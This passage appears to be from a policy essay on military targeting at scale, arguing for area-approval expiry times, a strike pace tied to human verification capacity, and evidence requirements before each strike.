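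The ICRC's restriction to objects that are military by nature would make this safer, because an object's type alone would largely establish whether it is a military target. The approach works for warships far out at sea, air-defence radars and launchers leaving a known tunnel in empty country. It fails for a container lorry, whose appearance does not show whether it is military, and for a person, who may surrender.

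Rules about an area also go out of date. If civilian vehicles enter it at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance that at least one has entered after *t* hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If a vehicle enters an area every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one has entered is about 10% after an hour and 91% after a day. A commander who approves an area in the morning should therefore set an expiry time for the approval or require a sensor to confirm that the area is still clear. The mines on Iranian roads had neither safeguard to protect a fuel tanker, unless they could switch themselves off.

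### Making the pace depend on the checking

Others would slow the campaign to the speed at which people can verify targets. Just Security criticises the Senate bills for ignoring the pace and scale of operations, and cites a count by the monitoring group Airwars of 17,000 targets in Iran over 40 days. On this view, if people cannot check that many targets, the attacker should strike fewer, because the legal duty applies to every attack, however long the list. Better software would still help, but a command would have to show that its reviewers could keep up before using the software to add targets.

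Such a limit need not be very low. The Iranian total averages 425 targets a day, close to the 440 in Gaza, so a similar team of about 85 people across two armed forces could spend two hours checking each target. Software could also reduce the work. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that it could automatically compare targets with public websites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

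Commanders have good reasons to resist the limit. An enemy who knew about it could use decoys to take up the reviewers' time, and a slower campaign may last longer and kill more people. A limit that applied to launchers would also protect those about to fire. For these reasons, the limit suits buildings and named people, targets that an attacker can usually check in advance, much better than it suits moving weapons.

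A command could enforce a rule on review time by requiring particular evidence before each strike. Counting hours would be the wrong way to do it, since the team in Kabul watched a car for eight hours and became more confident in a mistaken judgment. For a building, the evidence might be an image from the past month and a note from someone who had looked for signs of civilian use. If either was missing, the building would stay off that day's list, and planners could strike a target they had already checked.
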